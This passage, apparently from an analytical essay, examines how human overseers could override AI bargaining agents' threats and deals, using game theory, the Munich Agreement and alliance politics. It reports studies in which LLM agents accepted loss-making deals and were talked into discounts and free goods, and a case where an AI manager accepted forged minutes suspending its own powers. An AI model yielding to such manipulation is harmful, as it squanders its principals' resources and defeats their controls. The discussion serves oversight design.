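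Leaving does not always hurt the other side. Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* describes an inventor and a manufacturer who may renegotiate their contract before the manufacturer launches a product worth 10. The manufacturer can leave the talks by launching under the old contract, which gives it 1 and the inventor 9. Without that option, they would split the 10 equally.

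According to the principle, an exit worth 1 should not affect a deal worth 5. Watson shows a second possible outcome, in which the manufacturer gets only 1. If the inventor expects the manufacturer to launch as soon as either of them rejects a proposal, the inventor has no reason to accept less than 9. The exit then helps the inventor at the expense of the manufacturer, even though only the manufacturer can use it. An override that treated every exit as an escalation would stop the manufacturer's overseers from paying the inventor in full.

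### Choosing in advance what happens if the talks fail

The outside option principle takes the alternatives to a deal as given, but A can also choose what it will do if there is no deal. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his theory of bargaining to include such threats. As Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe the model, each party first makes a binding threat about how it will act if the talks fail. The two threats together determine what each party gets without a deal, and the parties then bargain from there. The model predicts the deal with the highest product of the parties' gains over the no-deal outcome, and Zeuthen's rule leads to the same deal.

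| What A will do if the talks fail | Payoffs without a deal (A, B) | Gain to share | Predicted deal (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the canal open | 25, 25 | 50 | 50, 50 |
| Close the canal | 15, 5 | 80 | 55, 45 |

If A carried out the threat, A would lose 10 units and B would lose 20, so making the threat brings A 5 extra units. A could win 20 with a final offer that B had to take or leave, but A gains less here because B can bargain too in Nash's model. If A's overseers replace the threat of closure with a plan to leave peacefully, B can expect 5 more units even though neither side has left. Binmore and colleagues warn that this holds only if the threats bind the parties, and the purpose of an override is to undo such commitments.

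DiGiovanni makes the same separation in his 2026 model of bargaining between AIs. Each side acts on its policy for failed talks only if both lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% and 70% of a resource. In one of his examples, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in. Otherwise it accepts no less than half, and it fights if they disagree.

Overseers could keep the demand for half but change the last instruction from fighting to leaving the resource alone. The other side would then be no worse off if it agreed and better off if it refused, so the change is a concession under the reply-by-reply test. It is the same change as the last row of the table of A's acts. Ending the talks now is much harder to classify because it also takes the offer away.

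DiGiovanni assumes that all commitments are fully credible and that only two agents interact at a time, so his model leaves out reputation. Reputation may matter a great deal for exits. When a supplier walks out on one customer, its other customers learn how patient it is, and many others will see what an agent does if it negotiates with thousands of firms.

### Strikes, lockouts and pauses

Workers stop working in a strike, or are kept from working by their employer in a lockout, but the two sides can go on negotiating. A pause is almost the reverse, because it stops the talks while ordinary dealings continue. An exit stops both the talks and the dealings.

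American law distinguishes withholding work from refusing to negotiate. In *NLRB v. Katz* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court said that workers who use partial strikes may still be willing to negotiate, and that as long as they are and the talks have not reached an impasse, the employer must keep bargaining. The employer in the case, a steel fabricator, had kept meeting with the union but changed its employees' terms without consulting it. The Court held that this broke the duty to bargain in much the same way as a flat refusal, even if the company wanted an agreement. A party can therefore stop bargaining in substance while still attending meetings.

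One of the company's changes made its employees better off. It had offered the union an immediate rise of $7.50 a week, with further rises of $5 after one and two years for the lower-paid. Soon after the union refused, the company announced rises of $5 every three months for those earning under $75, and every six months for those earning $75 to $90. The Court took this as conclusive evidence of bad faith, since a company that wanted an agreement would have offered the better terms to the union first.

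If B stands for the employees, the raise would count as a concession under the reply-by-reply test, because they have more money whatever their union does next. But the test would not account for the harm to the union, which the company had made to look useless. Overseers who order their agent to hand over something extra should therefore do it through the talks, particularly when the other side's agent represents many people.

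Another of the company's changes could not be clearly classed as an escalation or a concession. It cut paid sick leave from ten days a year to five but raised the number of unused days that employees could carry over from five to ten. The Court observed that some employees might see this as a loss and others as an improvement, and that a divided union might have to be vague about what it wanted.

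A strike is easier to classify. Suppose A keeps its offer of 40 units open but closes the canal until B signs. B still gets 40 by accepting at once and 5 by refusing for good. If it waits a month and then accepts, it gets 37.1 instead of 38.8, because the closure cuts its supply while it waits. The strike makes one reply worse and none better, so it is an escalation. Reopening the canal while the talks continue is a concession.

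The difference between a strike and an exit also affects bargaining power. Muthoo distinguishes outside options from *inside options*, which are what the parties get while they disagree. Aruna's inside option is the pleasure of living in her house until she sells it. Binmore and colleagues say that the right starting point for wage talks during a strike is what each side receives while the strike lasts. Jobs elsewhere matter only if they are better than the deal the workers could expect. The larger a union's strike fund or a firm's stock of finished goods, the less a stoppage hurts it and the better the terms it can get. Muthoo's example is Margaret Thatcher's government, which had the Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before facing the miners' union.

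Stockpiling of this kind doesn't change the other side's payoffs from its replies, so it does not count as a move under the test. Yet it can shift the final deal as much as a threat can. A concession-only override would not cover an agent quietly filling its reservoirs before the talks.

Strikes can also reveal information. A firm that claims it cannot afford a raise has a reason to lie, but if it endures a long strike rather than pay, that is some evidence it was telling the truth. Muthoo treats costly delay more generally as a way for one side to convey what the other does not know. An order to end a strike early may therefore stop the harm without settling the underlying disagreement.

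### Should overseers always be free to leave?

There is a case for exempting peaceful exit from the rule altogether. Nobody owes anybody a deal, and by Frankfurt's baseline B is no worse off than if it had never met A. The overseers would also not need to know anything about B's preferences. The outside option principle suggests that negotiators could not gain much by abusing the exemption, since in most negotiations they would lose more than they gained by leaving.

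The need to be able to shut agents down is another reason to let them walk away from a negotiation. An agent that people switch off partway through has left the talks, so a rule against leaving could end up forbidding shutdown, which would be a bad result for a rule meant to improve safety.

But some parties cannot manage alone. Suppose B's own wells would give it only 3 units, A still offers 40, and closing the canal would leave B with nothing. A peaceful exit moves B from (40, 0) to (3, 3), so B loses 37 units if it would have accepted and gains 3 if it would have refused. For a party this dependent, leaving does almost as much damage as closing the canal.

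This exit still counts as a concession under the worst-case criterion, because B's worst case improves from 0 to 3. By expected payoff, it is a concession only if B had less than a 7.5% chance of accepting, and a district with dry wells would almost certainly have accepted. So the criterion that seemed safest for A's overseers allows the exit when B is least able to bear it.

In Muthoo's account of marriage, dependence affects bargaining before anyone has left. When neither partner would do well after a divorce, the one who suffers less from quarrels at home tends to get the better deal. Once the husband has an attractive life outside the marriage, his threat to divorce becomes credible and alone determines the division, so the wife loses whatever advantage she had at home. Muthoo notes that jobs and education have improved married women's share, partly by making leaving less frightening.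 B's district would gain in the same way if it could dig deeper wells.

Some institutions do not let one side leave alone. In *Going alone together*, Manzini and Mariotti analyse negotiations, such as employment talks, divorce, inheritance and arbitration, in which the parties may take up outside opportunities only if both consent. A consent rule would protect a dependent B, but it would also let B keep A's agent negotiating indefinitely, which is hard to reconcile with a right to switch the agent off.

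Switching off the agent doesn't have to end its offer, though. A's overseers could cancel the canal threat, stop the agent and leave the offer of 40 with a neutral third party. B could then accept the offer for as long as the agent would have kept it open. With dry wells, B's position would go from (40, 0) to (40, 3), which is a concession even though A's agent is no longer running. The overseers would still have to make sure that somebody delivers the water if B accepts.

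## Is dropping a threat that protects a third party a concession?

Diverting the stream would give B 10 units and take away village C's 20, and A has threatened to close the canal if B does it. Suppose A's overseers want to drop this threat. B can accept or refuse the deal, and it can divert the stream or leave it alone, so it has four replies. The table gives B's payoff from each, assuming that a closure reduces B's payoff by 20 units with or without a deal.

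| B's reply | Both threats in place | A drops the threat about the stream | A drops only the threat to close the canal if B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts, leaves the stream alone | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Accepts, diverts the stream | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Refuses, leaves the stream alone | 5 | 5 | 25 |
| Refuses, diverts the stream | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Dropping the threat about the stream raises one of B's payoffs and lowers none, so it is a concession under the reply-by-reply test. It also makes diverting the stream B's best reply, so C loses its water. The test compares only B's payoffs, so C's loss does not affect the result.

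The last column shows that the overseers may do better to drop the threat over the deal and keep the one over the stream. A uses the same canal for both threats, so once B has refused the deal, the canal is closed anyway and B loses nothing more by diverting the stream. If A closes the canal only if B diverts the stream, B does better to leave the stream alone even after refusing the deal, because it gets 25 units instead of 15. Dropping the threat over the deal is therefore a concession to B that also protects C.

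### Threats on behalf of others

Extended deterrence is a state's threat to retaliate against an attack on another state, usually an ally. The American promise to defend Japan and South Korea, with nuclear weapons if necessary, is an example. Such threats are harder to believe than threats of self-defence. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling suggests that, roughly speaking, a state has to make its threats to defend places abroad credible, whereas its threats to defend the homeland are credible even if unspoken. He describes declaring war on Germany over its attack on Poland as a matter of policy, not a reflex.

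A has the same difficulty. If B signs the deal and then diverts the stream, closing the canal would leave A with 50 units instead of 60 and would not give C its water back. B can expect A's overseers to cancel the closure, so the override weakens the protective threat even if nobody ever uses it. Weakening the threats A makes on its own behalf harms A's district, which chose the safeguard, but weakening the threat about the stream harms C, which had no say in it.

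Allies worry that a threat protecting them will be dropped. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, describes states as caught between fear of *abandonment*, in which an ally goes back on its specific obligation, and fear of *entrapment*, in which an ally drags them into a conflict they do not want. Supporting an ally firmly reduces the risk of abandonment but may make the ally more aggressive, while conciliating an opponent may make the opponent push harder. A firm, explicit commitment to an ally gives a state more leverage over its opponent, but a vague one gives it more bargaining power over the ally.

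A state that makes a concession to an opponent can therefore lose friends. Before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, realised that the tightening links between Britain, France and Russia were provoking Germany. According to Snyder, he could do little to loosen them because he feared that France and Russia would abandon Britain if he tried. If A drops its threat about the stream, other villages under A's protection may likewise look for a new protector.

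### Munich

The Munich Agreement of 1938 is a notorious example of a concession at an ally's expense. Under a 1925 treaty, France and Czechoslovakia had each promised to help the other if Germany broke its arbitration treaties with them "by an unprovoked recourse to arms," as Time's *The Treaties* reported. In 1938 Hitler demanded the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia with a largely German population. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Munich Agreement (September 29, 1938)*, France was unwilling to fight without Britain, and the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, wanted to avoid a European war whatever the consequences.

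Britain and France put pressure on Czechoslovakia first. According to a report from Prague in the New Zealand Herald's *Anglo-French Terms* (1938), they told it that if its refusal to yield led to war, France would not fulfil its obligations and Britain had none. Czechoslovakia gave in, but Hitler then demanded that German troops enter the Sudetenland by 1 October.

On 26 September 1938, the British Foreign Office warned that if Germany attacked Czechoslovakia despite Chamberlain's efforts, France would have to come to Czechoslovakia's aid, and Britain and Russia would stand by France. The statement, reprinted in Hansard (1939), the record of debates in Parliament, also noted that the French, British and Czechoslovak governments had already conceded the transfer of the Sudeten areas. By then, the threat protected Czechoslovakia against invasion but not against losing those areas.

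Three days later, Germany, Britain, France and Italy agreed that German troops would begin to occupy the area on 1 October. The Czechoslovak government took no part in the talks, but the agreement made it responsible for leaving installations there undamaged. The signatories took responsibility for seeing that the terms were fulfilled. Britain and France had gone from threatening Germany on Czechoslovakia's behalf to helping enforce a German demand against it. In return, Hitler gave up any claim to the rest of the country, which he seized the following March.

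Under the reply-by-reply test, this was a concession to Germany. Marching into the Sudetenland had carried a risk of war with three powers, and now it carried none. Churchill, who opposed the agreement, thought only one side had made concessions. He compared Hitler to a robber who demands one pound at pistol point, then two, and finally settles for one pound, seventeen shillings and sixpence. The robber's last position is a concession of an eighth of a pound from his second demand, but it is still almost 90% more than his first.

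The philosopher Margalit (2006), in *Indecent Compromise, Decent Peace*, disagrees with Churchill's view that Munich was simply a surrender. The coercion fell on Czechoslovakia, which was the victim of the agreement and not a party to it. Chamberlain never claimed to have been coerced, so Margalit describes Britain and France as "compromising at the expense of Czechoslovakia". He still considers Munich a *rotten compromise*, one that nobody should accept, come what may.

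Margalit considers the Munich agreement rotten because the other signatory was Hitler, whose regime rejected the idea of a shared humanity on which morality rests. What Czechoslovakia lost has little to do with it. He imagines that Walther Rathenau, a statesman of the democratic Weimar Republic, had made the same demand in the name of the Sudeten Germans' right to self-determination. That argument would have been flawed, partly because Czechoslovakia would have lost its defences, but it would have been a moral argument. Margalit's reason may explain why Munich has a worse reputation than other bad bargains, but it does not help C, because an ordinary neighbour with no such ideology can still leave a village without water.

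### Seven ways to concede to several parties

A definition of concession could instead take C's loss into account directly. Endriss faced a similar problem when he extended the monotonic concession protocol from two parties to several, because a new proposal can benefit one of the other parties and hurt another. He lists seven definitions. The table applies them to A dropping the threat about the stream in three cases, assuming B accepts the deal either way and A so keeps its 60 units. In the first case, B rises from 40 units to 50 and C falls from 20 to 0. In the second, the stream is worth 30 units to B. In the third, C is a rich town that falls from 200 units to 180.

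| Definition | What the change must do | Stream worth 10 to B | Stream worth 30 to B | C is a rich town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | make every other party better off | no | no | no |
| Weak | make at least one other party better off | yes | yes | yes |
| Pareto | make at least one other party better off and none worse off | no | no | no |
| Utilitarian | raise the sum of the others' payoffs | no (60 to 50) | yes (60 to 70) | no (240 to 230) |
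| Egalitarian | raise the lowest payoff among the others | no (20 to 0) | no (20 to 0) | yes (40 to 50) |
| Nash | raise the product of the others' payoffs | no (800 to 0) | no (800 to 0) | yes (8,000 to 9,000) |
| Egocentric | make the mover itself worse off | no | no | no |

In the original dispute, only the weak definition makes dropping the threat a concession. If the stream is worth 30 units to B, the utilitarian definition also makes it one. A would then have to threaten a loss of more than 20 units, since B would otherwise divert the stream and accept the punishment. If C is rich, the utilitarian definition does not count dropping the threat as a concession, but the egalitarian and Nash definitions do, because B is then poorer than C.

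The egocentric definition rules out all three cases because A gives up nothing of its own. Britain and France gave up none of their own territory at Munich either. The definition captures a common complaint about such deals, that the people being generous are not the ones who bear the loss. But under this definition, a change that hurt both A and C and helped nobody would also be a concession.

Endriss wrote his definitions for proposals, so applying them to threats goes beyond his paper. In his protocol, the parties reach an agreement only when one party's proposal is at least as good for every other party as that party's own current proposal. A party that dislikes a proposal can therefore hold out for something better, which makes the weak definition fairly harmless. C has no such protection, because A can drop the threat and B can then divert the stream without asking C.

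Endriss also excludes any deal that gives a party less than it would get if the talks failed. If C keeps its 20 units when nobody touches the stream, a deal in which C loses them leaves it 20 units below that level, so his framework would exclude it. The comparisons in the table work only because they use total amounts of water. They show how the definitions treat C, not what Endriss would recommend.

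### Whose losses count

Every definition except the egocentric one refers to "the other agents", so the result depends on whether C is one of them. If only the parties at the table count, A has conceded under the first six definitions, because B is better off. The reply-by-reply test also counts only those parties. There is a practical case for this, since almost every bargain affects outsiders. If A raises its offer from 40 to 50 units, A has less water left to sell, and a farm downstream that used to buy it may go short. A rule that counted the farm's loss might forbid the most obvious concession A can make. But a rule that counts only the parties at the table would have allowed the Munich Agreement, which gave Germany part of Czechoslovakia without Czechoslovakia at the table.

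Counting everyone affected protects C but is hard to apply. Under the Pareto definition, the downstream farm could block a better offer to B, and the overseers would have to find out who else was affected before they could act. Adding up the gains and losses would stop a small loss from blocking a large gain, but would also let B take the whole stream if the water was worth 30 units to B.

Any total of the good and harm done also depends on forecasts. The people affected by the Munich Agreement in September 1938 included some three million Sudeten Germans, many of whom wanted to join Germany, and the British and French, who were preparing for war. Anyone who believed that Hitler would stop at the Sudetenland could have concluded that the agreement did more good than harm.

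A narrower answer is to count only outsiders to whom A owes a duty. In *High, Dry and Allied*, Rubin (2026) asks when a state may refuse to defend an ally under attack. He treats the ally as holding a *claim right* to be defended, meaning a right that puts someone else under a duty. The duty comes from a solemn promise made by the state to which the ally has entrusted its security. By this standard, C counts if A has promised to protect the stream, but the farm does not count, because A never promised to keep selling it water.

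Overseers can find out what their agent has promised much more easily than they can trace a move's effects on everyone. The drawback is that a village that was promised nothing gets no protection, even if it would lose just as much. If A had threatened B over the stream without saying anything to C, the overseers could drop the threat.

#### When the protection is a pretext

A party can also claim to be protecting somebody to justify a threat it wants to make anyway. In 1938, for example, Hitler invoked the Sudeten Germans' right to self-determination to make his plans look legitimate, according to German History in Documents and Images, although his war minister had drawn up an invasion plan the year before.

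Suppose German officials had held a concession-only override and wanted to cancel Hitler's threat to Czechoslovakia. If only the bargaining parties counted, they could have cancelled it. If everyone affected counted, the Pareto definition would have ruled out cancelling it, because Sudeten Germans who wanted to join Germany would have been worse off without the threat. If only those to whom Germany owed a duty counted, the result would have depended on what Hitler had promised the Sudeten Germans, and someone who needs a pretext will make such promises freely. Either way of protecting third parties would therefore partly shield threats made by people who only pretend to protect them.

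Overseers can ask whether the outsider would lose something it already has. C would lose its 20 units, whereas the Sudeten Germans would only have failed to gain union with Germany. Overseers would also have to check the facts, because someone could invent a harm, as Hitler did when he falsely claimed that the Czechoslovak government had killed 300 Sudeten Germans.

Another test is whether the threat ends when the danger does. In early September 1938, Czechoslovakia's president agreed to nearly everything the Sudeten German party had asked for, but the party had instructions from Hitler to avoid a compromise and soon broke off the talks. In the water dispute, B could offer to let a neutral engineer lock the gate that controls the stream. If A then kept up its threat, protecting C would no longer explain it.

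#### When the ally is the one who provokes

A sincere protector can have the opposite problem, when its threat shields C while C does harm. Suppose C starts pumping water out of B's wells at night, confident that B will not dare to touch the stream. Murphy, writing for the Heritage Foundation, an American think tank, gives Austria-Hungary in 1914 as perhaps the most famous example. With German backing, it felt safe making humiliating demands of Serbia, although Serbia had Russia as an ally.

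If only the negotiating parties count, the overseers can drop the threat, but they could also have dropped it when C was behaving well. If everyone affected counts, the Pareto definition forbids dropping it however badly C has behaved, because C would lose its water. Only the rule based on duties takes C's conduct into account, because a party can lose a right through its own actions.

Rubin sets two conditions under which a state may refuse to defend an ally even if its own survival is not at stake. It must reasonably believe that the ally is very likely to entrap it soon, and it must have clearly told the ally of its concerns without reducing the danger. He imagines a new government in Athens that plans to provoke a Turkish attack on a Greek drilling ship, so that France will have to join a war over Cyprus. France protests, first through diplomats and then in a call between the two leaders,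 but Greece goes ahead. In Rubin's view, Greece forfeits its right to French help until it changes course, because it is exploiting a promise of defence to fight an offensive war.

Rubin also argues that if China told North Korea it would not fight in a war that North Korea had provoked, North Korea would have less reason to provoke one. This works only if the ally knows the rule in advance. If the overseers used an override without warning, it would not restrain C, and it would not meet Rubin's second condition either. In the water dispute, A should first tell C to stop pumping from B's wells or lose A's protection. The overseers could drop the threat only if C kept pumping.

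Protectors who have grown tired of their promises can abuse this exception. The terms in the New Zealand Herald included a warning that refusing the plan would brand the Czechs as responsible for the consequences. Britain and France were treating a country that wanted to keep its own territory as if it were provoking a war. Rubin's conditions would not have excused them, because he uses "entrapment" only for reckless wars that are in effect offensive. But judging an ally's conduct takes time and evidence, and those judging may benefit from finding the ally at fault.

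### A promise to hold firm

A may have promised C to threaten B and to keep up the threat under pressure. The overseers then cannot drop the threat without breaking a promise to C. A concession-only override is supposed to let overseers cancel threats while leaving promises alone, but here the same commitment is both a threat to B and a promise to C. Under the reply-by-reply test, breaking a promise to B is an escalation, but breaking one to C does not affect B's payoffs, except perhaps to improve them.

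A rule that stopped overseers from cancelling any threat the agent has promised an outsider to keep would be easy to exploit. An agent could promise a friendly outsider never to offer B more than 40 units, and the overseers could not then raise the offer. Schelling's house buyer similarly bet a third party that he would not pay more than $16,000.

A narrower rule would protect only promises that shield an outsider from harm by the other side. The promise to C would qualify, because B would take C's water. The bet would not, because the third party would gain $5,000 if the buyer paid more. Overseers could still cancel a commitment like the bet, though their side might have to pay the penalty.

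It would help if the agent needed the overseers' approval before promising protection. They could then refuse while C still had time to find another protector or dig its own wells. They could also limit the promise, as France and Czechoslovakia did in 1925 by covering only unprovoked attacks. The ally would then know how it could lose its protection, but the two sides may still disagree about what counts as provocation.

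Overseers who have made the promise and now want to remove the threat can protect C in another way. A could replace the water that C loses for 20 units, but it would be cheaper to pay B 11 units a year to leave the stream alone. B would then get 51 units by signing and leaving the stream, compared with 50 by signing and diverting it. C would keep its 20 units and A would have 49. Paying B is cheaper because B gains only half of what C loses when the stream is diverted.

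Replacing the threat with this payment is a concession under the reply-by-reply test, and also under the Pareto definition, since B gains and C loses nothing. The payment keeps the letter of a promise to protect the stream but would break a promise to keep up the threat, so C would have to agree to the change. C might well hesitate, because the threat cost A nothing as long as B believed it, while the payment falls due every year, and B may learn that it can earn more by threatening other villages.

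## Is accepting a ruinous deal a concession?

A gives up little by giving B 11 units a year to leave the stream alone, but some concessions give up far more. Suppose B demands 98 of the 100 units, and A's overseers, who are tired of the quarrel, order their agent to accept. Their district keeps 2 units, when it would have had 15 after closing the canal or 25 after leaving the talks.

Between two parties, this move is a concession under every definition, because A's share falls from 60 to 2 and B gets more than it would have by either accepting or refusing A's offer. It is harder to decide whether an override should allow the move.

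The question doesn't arise in the two-party protocol, because Endriss allows no deals that are worse for a party than failed talks. This rules out a deal that gives A 2 units when failed talks would give it 25. Real opponents can demand any terms, so the designers of an override have to set a limit themselves. They can set a *floor*, the worst terms for their own side that the override may accept. To do this, they need to know only their own side's payoffs.

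A deal can be ruinous in three ways. It can leave A worse off than walking away from the talks would. It can look good this year but weaken A in every later negotiation. Or it can be good for A but harm outsiders.

### Do AI agents accept deals that are worse than no deal?

An AI agent might give away 98 units on its own, even if its overseers would be unlikely to do so. A concession-only override could not repair the mistake, because taking back the offer would be an escalation. How well the design works therefore depends partly on how often AI agents accept bad deals.

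*When LLM Agents Negotiate* measured this in 9,840 negotiations between agents running on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In each one, a seller who can make an item for $30 negotiates with a retailer who resells it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment, and if they don't, neither earns anything. Only the retailer knows whether customers are likely to want about 80 items or about 40. Both agents were instructed to reject any deal that would lose them money.

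With the weakest group of models, one side still agreed to a loss in 19.2% of cases, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the flagships. Most of the failures came from GPT-4o-mini (36.2%) and Qwen2.5-14B (20.0%), the only two models that do not reason at length before answering.

Buyers made most of the mistakes. A seller only has to check that the payment covers $30 an item, while a buyer has to estimate how many items it will sell. Suppose the buyer orders 80 items, and demand averages 80 but typically varies by about 10. The buyer will sell only about 76 on average, because it sells fewer than 80 in a bad season and can't sell more than 80 in a good one. At $60 an item, its expected revenue is about $4,560. An agent that multiplies 80 by $60 gets $4,800 and would wrongly agree to pay $4,700.

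Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a simpler test in *The Automated but Risky Game*. Nine models haggled as buyers and sellers over 50 real products, including cars, electronics and houses. The instructions forbade buyers to exceed their budget and sellers to sell below wholesale cost. The budgets ranged from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost, so some negotiations should have ended in a refusal. The worst model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget 11.8% of the time as a buyer and sold below cost 7.9% of the time as a seller. When buyers had the smallest budget, it sold below cost almost 18.5% of the time.

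GPT-4o-mini had the lowest over-budget rate of the nine models, at 0.36%, although it did worst in the supply-chain study. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a likely reason is that comparing a price with a fixed limit is much easier than calculating an expected profit. This is a reason to give a model its floor as a number that people have already worked out.

A floor at the break-even point would miss many poor deals. When the flagship model Qwen3-Max bargained with a copy of itself in the supply-chain study, the buyer took 91% of the gains, leaving the seller only a small profit. Zhu and colleagues found that weaker sellers received 7% to 14% less from a DeepSeek-R1 buyer than DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in their study, did as the seller.

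People may not notice that their agent has done badly. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded employees' belongings. The company ran parallel versions of the market in which some people had a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Yet participants rated the two models' deals almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale with a midpoint of 4. Overseers who relied on their impression of a deal would probably miss such losses too.

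Customers can also talk an agent into a loss. In 2025 Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and employees persuaded it to give out discount codes and free goods. The shop began with $1,000 and ended with less than $800, according to Gadget Review's *Claude AI Tried Running a Shop and Failed Spectacularly*. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it too willing to grant requests.

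A trial in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom went worse. According to the newspaper's account, republished in To Vima, the agent gave away nearly all its stock within days and was more than $1,000 in the red. Many of the customers were trying to trick it, so an ordinary shop would probably lose less. Newer models may also be harder to fool.

For the second phase of its trial, Anthropic used newer models and added an AI manager, which prohibited prices with a margin below 50%. *Project Vend* (2025) reports that discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half. But the manager also tripled the number of refunds, doubled the number of store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. A price floor alone is therefore not enough, because an agent can give the same money away in another form. The limit has to cover everything the agent's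 side gives up.

In the newsroom, a journalist then produced forged minutes in which the company's board suspended the manager's powers. The manager accepted them, and everything became free again. A floor is safer when a separate program enforces it by checking the final terms and takes no part in the conversation. Neither the agent nor an AI supervisor should be able to waive the floor.

### Concessions that weaken the next negotiation

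Most of these deals were one-time bargains. When the same parties will bargain again, a deal can be far above one party's floor and still ruin that party if it makes the other side stronger next time.

Suppose that without threats, A and B would settle on 50 units each every year. B now offers A 55 units this year in return for ownership of the canal gate. A floor of 25 allows this deal. But the owner of the gate decides when the canal closes, so if next year's talks fail, B could leave A with 10 units and still get 25 itself. The deal that maximizes the product of their gains would then give A 42.5 units and B 57.5. A would gain 5 units once and lose 7.5 every year afterwards.

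*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) analyzes the outcome of a series of such concessions. In its model, two states repeatedly divide a territory. In each round, State 1 proposes a division, and State 2 either accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole territory permanently. In the simplest version, each state's chance of winning equals the share of the territory it held in the previous round.

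State 1 asks for as much as it can without making war worthwhile for State 2. Fearon shows that in each round it can take an extra share of

c(1 − δ)²

where c is what a war would cost State 2, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much a state values the next round compared with this one. For example, suppose that holding the whole territory is worth 1 per round, δ is 0.9 and c is 2. Holding everything for ever is then worth 10, and State 1 can take 2% of the territory in each round.

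If State 2 holds half the territory, it has two choices:

- If it fights, it has a 50% chance of winning 10 and pays 2 for the war, which makes 3.
- If it gives up 2%, it has 0.48 in this round. State 1's next demand will again leave it just as well off as if it fought, which by then will be worth 48% of 10, minus 2, or 2.8. Because that is a round away, it counts as 0.9 × 2.8, or 2.52. The total is again 3.

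State 2 gains nothing by fighting over 2%, and the same is true in the next round. After 25 rounds it has lost everything. None of these concessions is a mistake on its own, since fighting would never have been better. But if State 1 could have committed at the start to make no demands, State 2 would have kept half the territory forever, which is worth 5.

Whether such a slide ends in elimination depends on how much strength each piece of territory adds. If holding an extra 10% of the territory raised a state's chance of winning by only 5 percentage points, State 1's demands in this example would stop once it held 90%. If territory adds a lot of strength, a state that starts far enough ahead takes all or nearly all of the other's territory. Overseers would therefore have to estimate how much each concession strengthens the other side.

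An override could also speed up the slide, because only State 2's willingness to fight keeps each demand down to 2%. If State 1 expected State 2's overseers to cancel any war, it would have no reason to demand so little.

Fearon's states never fight, because State 1 can always ask for a slice too small to be worth a war. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) considers concessions that shift the balance of power suddenly, such as handing over a mountain pass. He shows that war breaks out if the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by keeping the peace.

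Suppose a territory is worth 100, war would destroy a fifth of that value, and each state has an even chance of winning. State 2 can expect 40 from fighting now. If it gives up the pass, State 1's chance of winning rises to 80%, so State 1 can expect 64 from a war and will accept no less in peace. That leaves State 2 with at most 36, so it does better to fight at once. If the pass raised State 1's chance only to 70%, State 1 would insist on 56 and State 2 could keep up to 44, so conceding would be better. At 75%, the two choices are equally good.

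Powell's examples of such objects are Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in the Six-Day War of 1967. He also points out that Britain went to war in 1939 because it had become increasingly confident that it was unwilling to give Hitler what he wanted, not because it was unsure what would satisfy him.

Overseers who ordered their side to hand over the pass would be making a concession, and the remaining territory might be well above any floor, yet their state would be worse off than if it had fought. A floor therefore needs a second condition that limits how far a deal may reduce what A would have if the *next* talks failed. Selling the gate would fail this condition because it would reduce that amount from 25 units to 10. The overseers' estimate of this amount may be rough, but they need to make it only for their own side.

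The parties can also bargain about the shift in power. B could pay for the gate and let a neutral operator run it, which would give B the income but no new power over A. If B refuses, that is some evidence that B wanted the gate for the power it would give over A.

### Terms that no price can make acceptable

A deal may satisfy both conditions and still be unacceptable because of its terms. Suppose B offers A 70 units of water if A lets B's chemical plant drain into the river that village C drinks from. A gets more water than it asked for, and its position in later talks is unchanged.

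The AI shop in *Project Vend* came close to a milder case of this. An employee proposed a contract to fix the price of a large amount of onions to be bought in January. The shop's agent and its AI manager were ready to agree to buy 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound when another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. The contract was worth $260, so a rule about losses would hardly have stopped it.

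Overseers could add a list of terms that no override may allow, such as illegal contracts and harm to people the agent has promised to protect. Margalit's rotten compromises would belong on it. The list would have the same difficulties as any rule about outsiders, including deciding whose losses count. It would also miss harms the overseers didn't foresee.

### What a known floor gives away

A floor of 25 units protects A from the simplest kind of ruin, since A's overseers could accept a demand for 75 but not one for 98. If B knows the floor, though, it can exploit it. Powell describes a model in which one state makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer and knows exactly what the other could get by fighting, so it offers that amount and no more. Similarly, B might have settled for 50, but now it can demand 75 and wait for A's overseers to overrule their agent. The floor keeps A from doing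 worse than it would by leaving, but A gains nothing from the deal.

A's overseers could set the floor at 40 instead, so that B could demand no more than 60. But suppose a town downstream offers B a deal worth 65 units. B will now accept nothing less from A, so the only deals that suit both sides leave A with between 25 and 35. The floor blocks all of them, so A makes no deal and ends up with 25.

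Even a floor of 25 can block a sensible surrender. Suppose B threatens to wreck A's wells, which would leave A with 5 units, and demands 80 in exchange for peace. A would do better to accept and keep 20 than to refuse, but the floor forbids it. This is a serious objection, because the override is meant to let people back down before a disaster. In a nuclear crisis like those in Payne's simulations, a floor might forbid the only order that could prevent a war.

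### Hidden and variable floors

One way to stop B from exploiting A's floor is to keep it secret. If B doesn't know the least A's overseers will accept, it risks losing the deal by demanding too much. Suppose B thinks the floor is equally likely to be 25 or 45. If it demands 75, it gets 75 if A accepts and 25 if the talks fail, an average of 50. If it demands 55, it gets 55 either way, so B asks for 55, and A keeps 45 units even if its true floor is 25.

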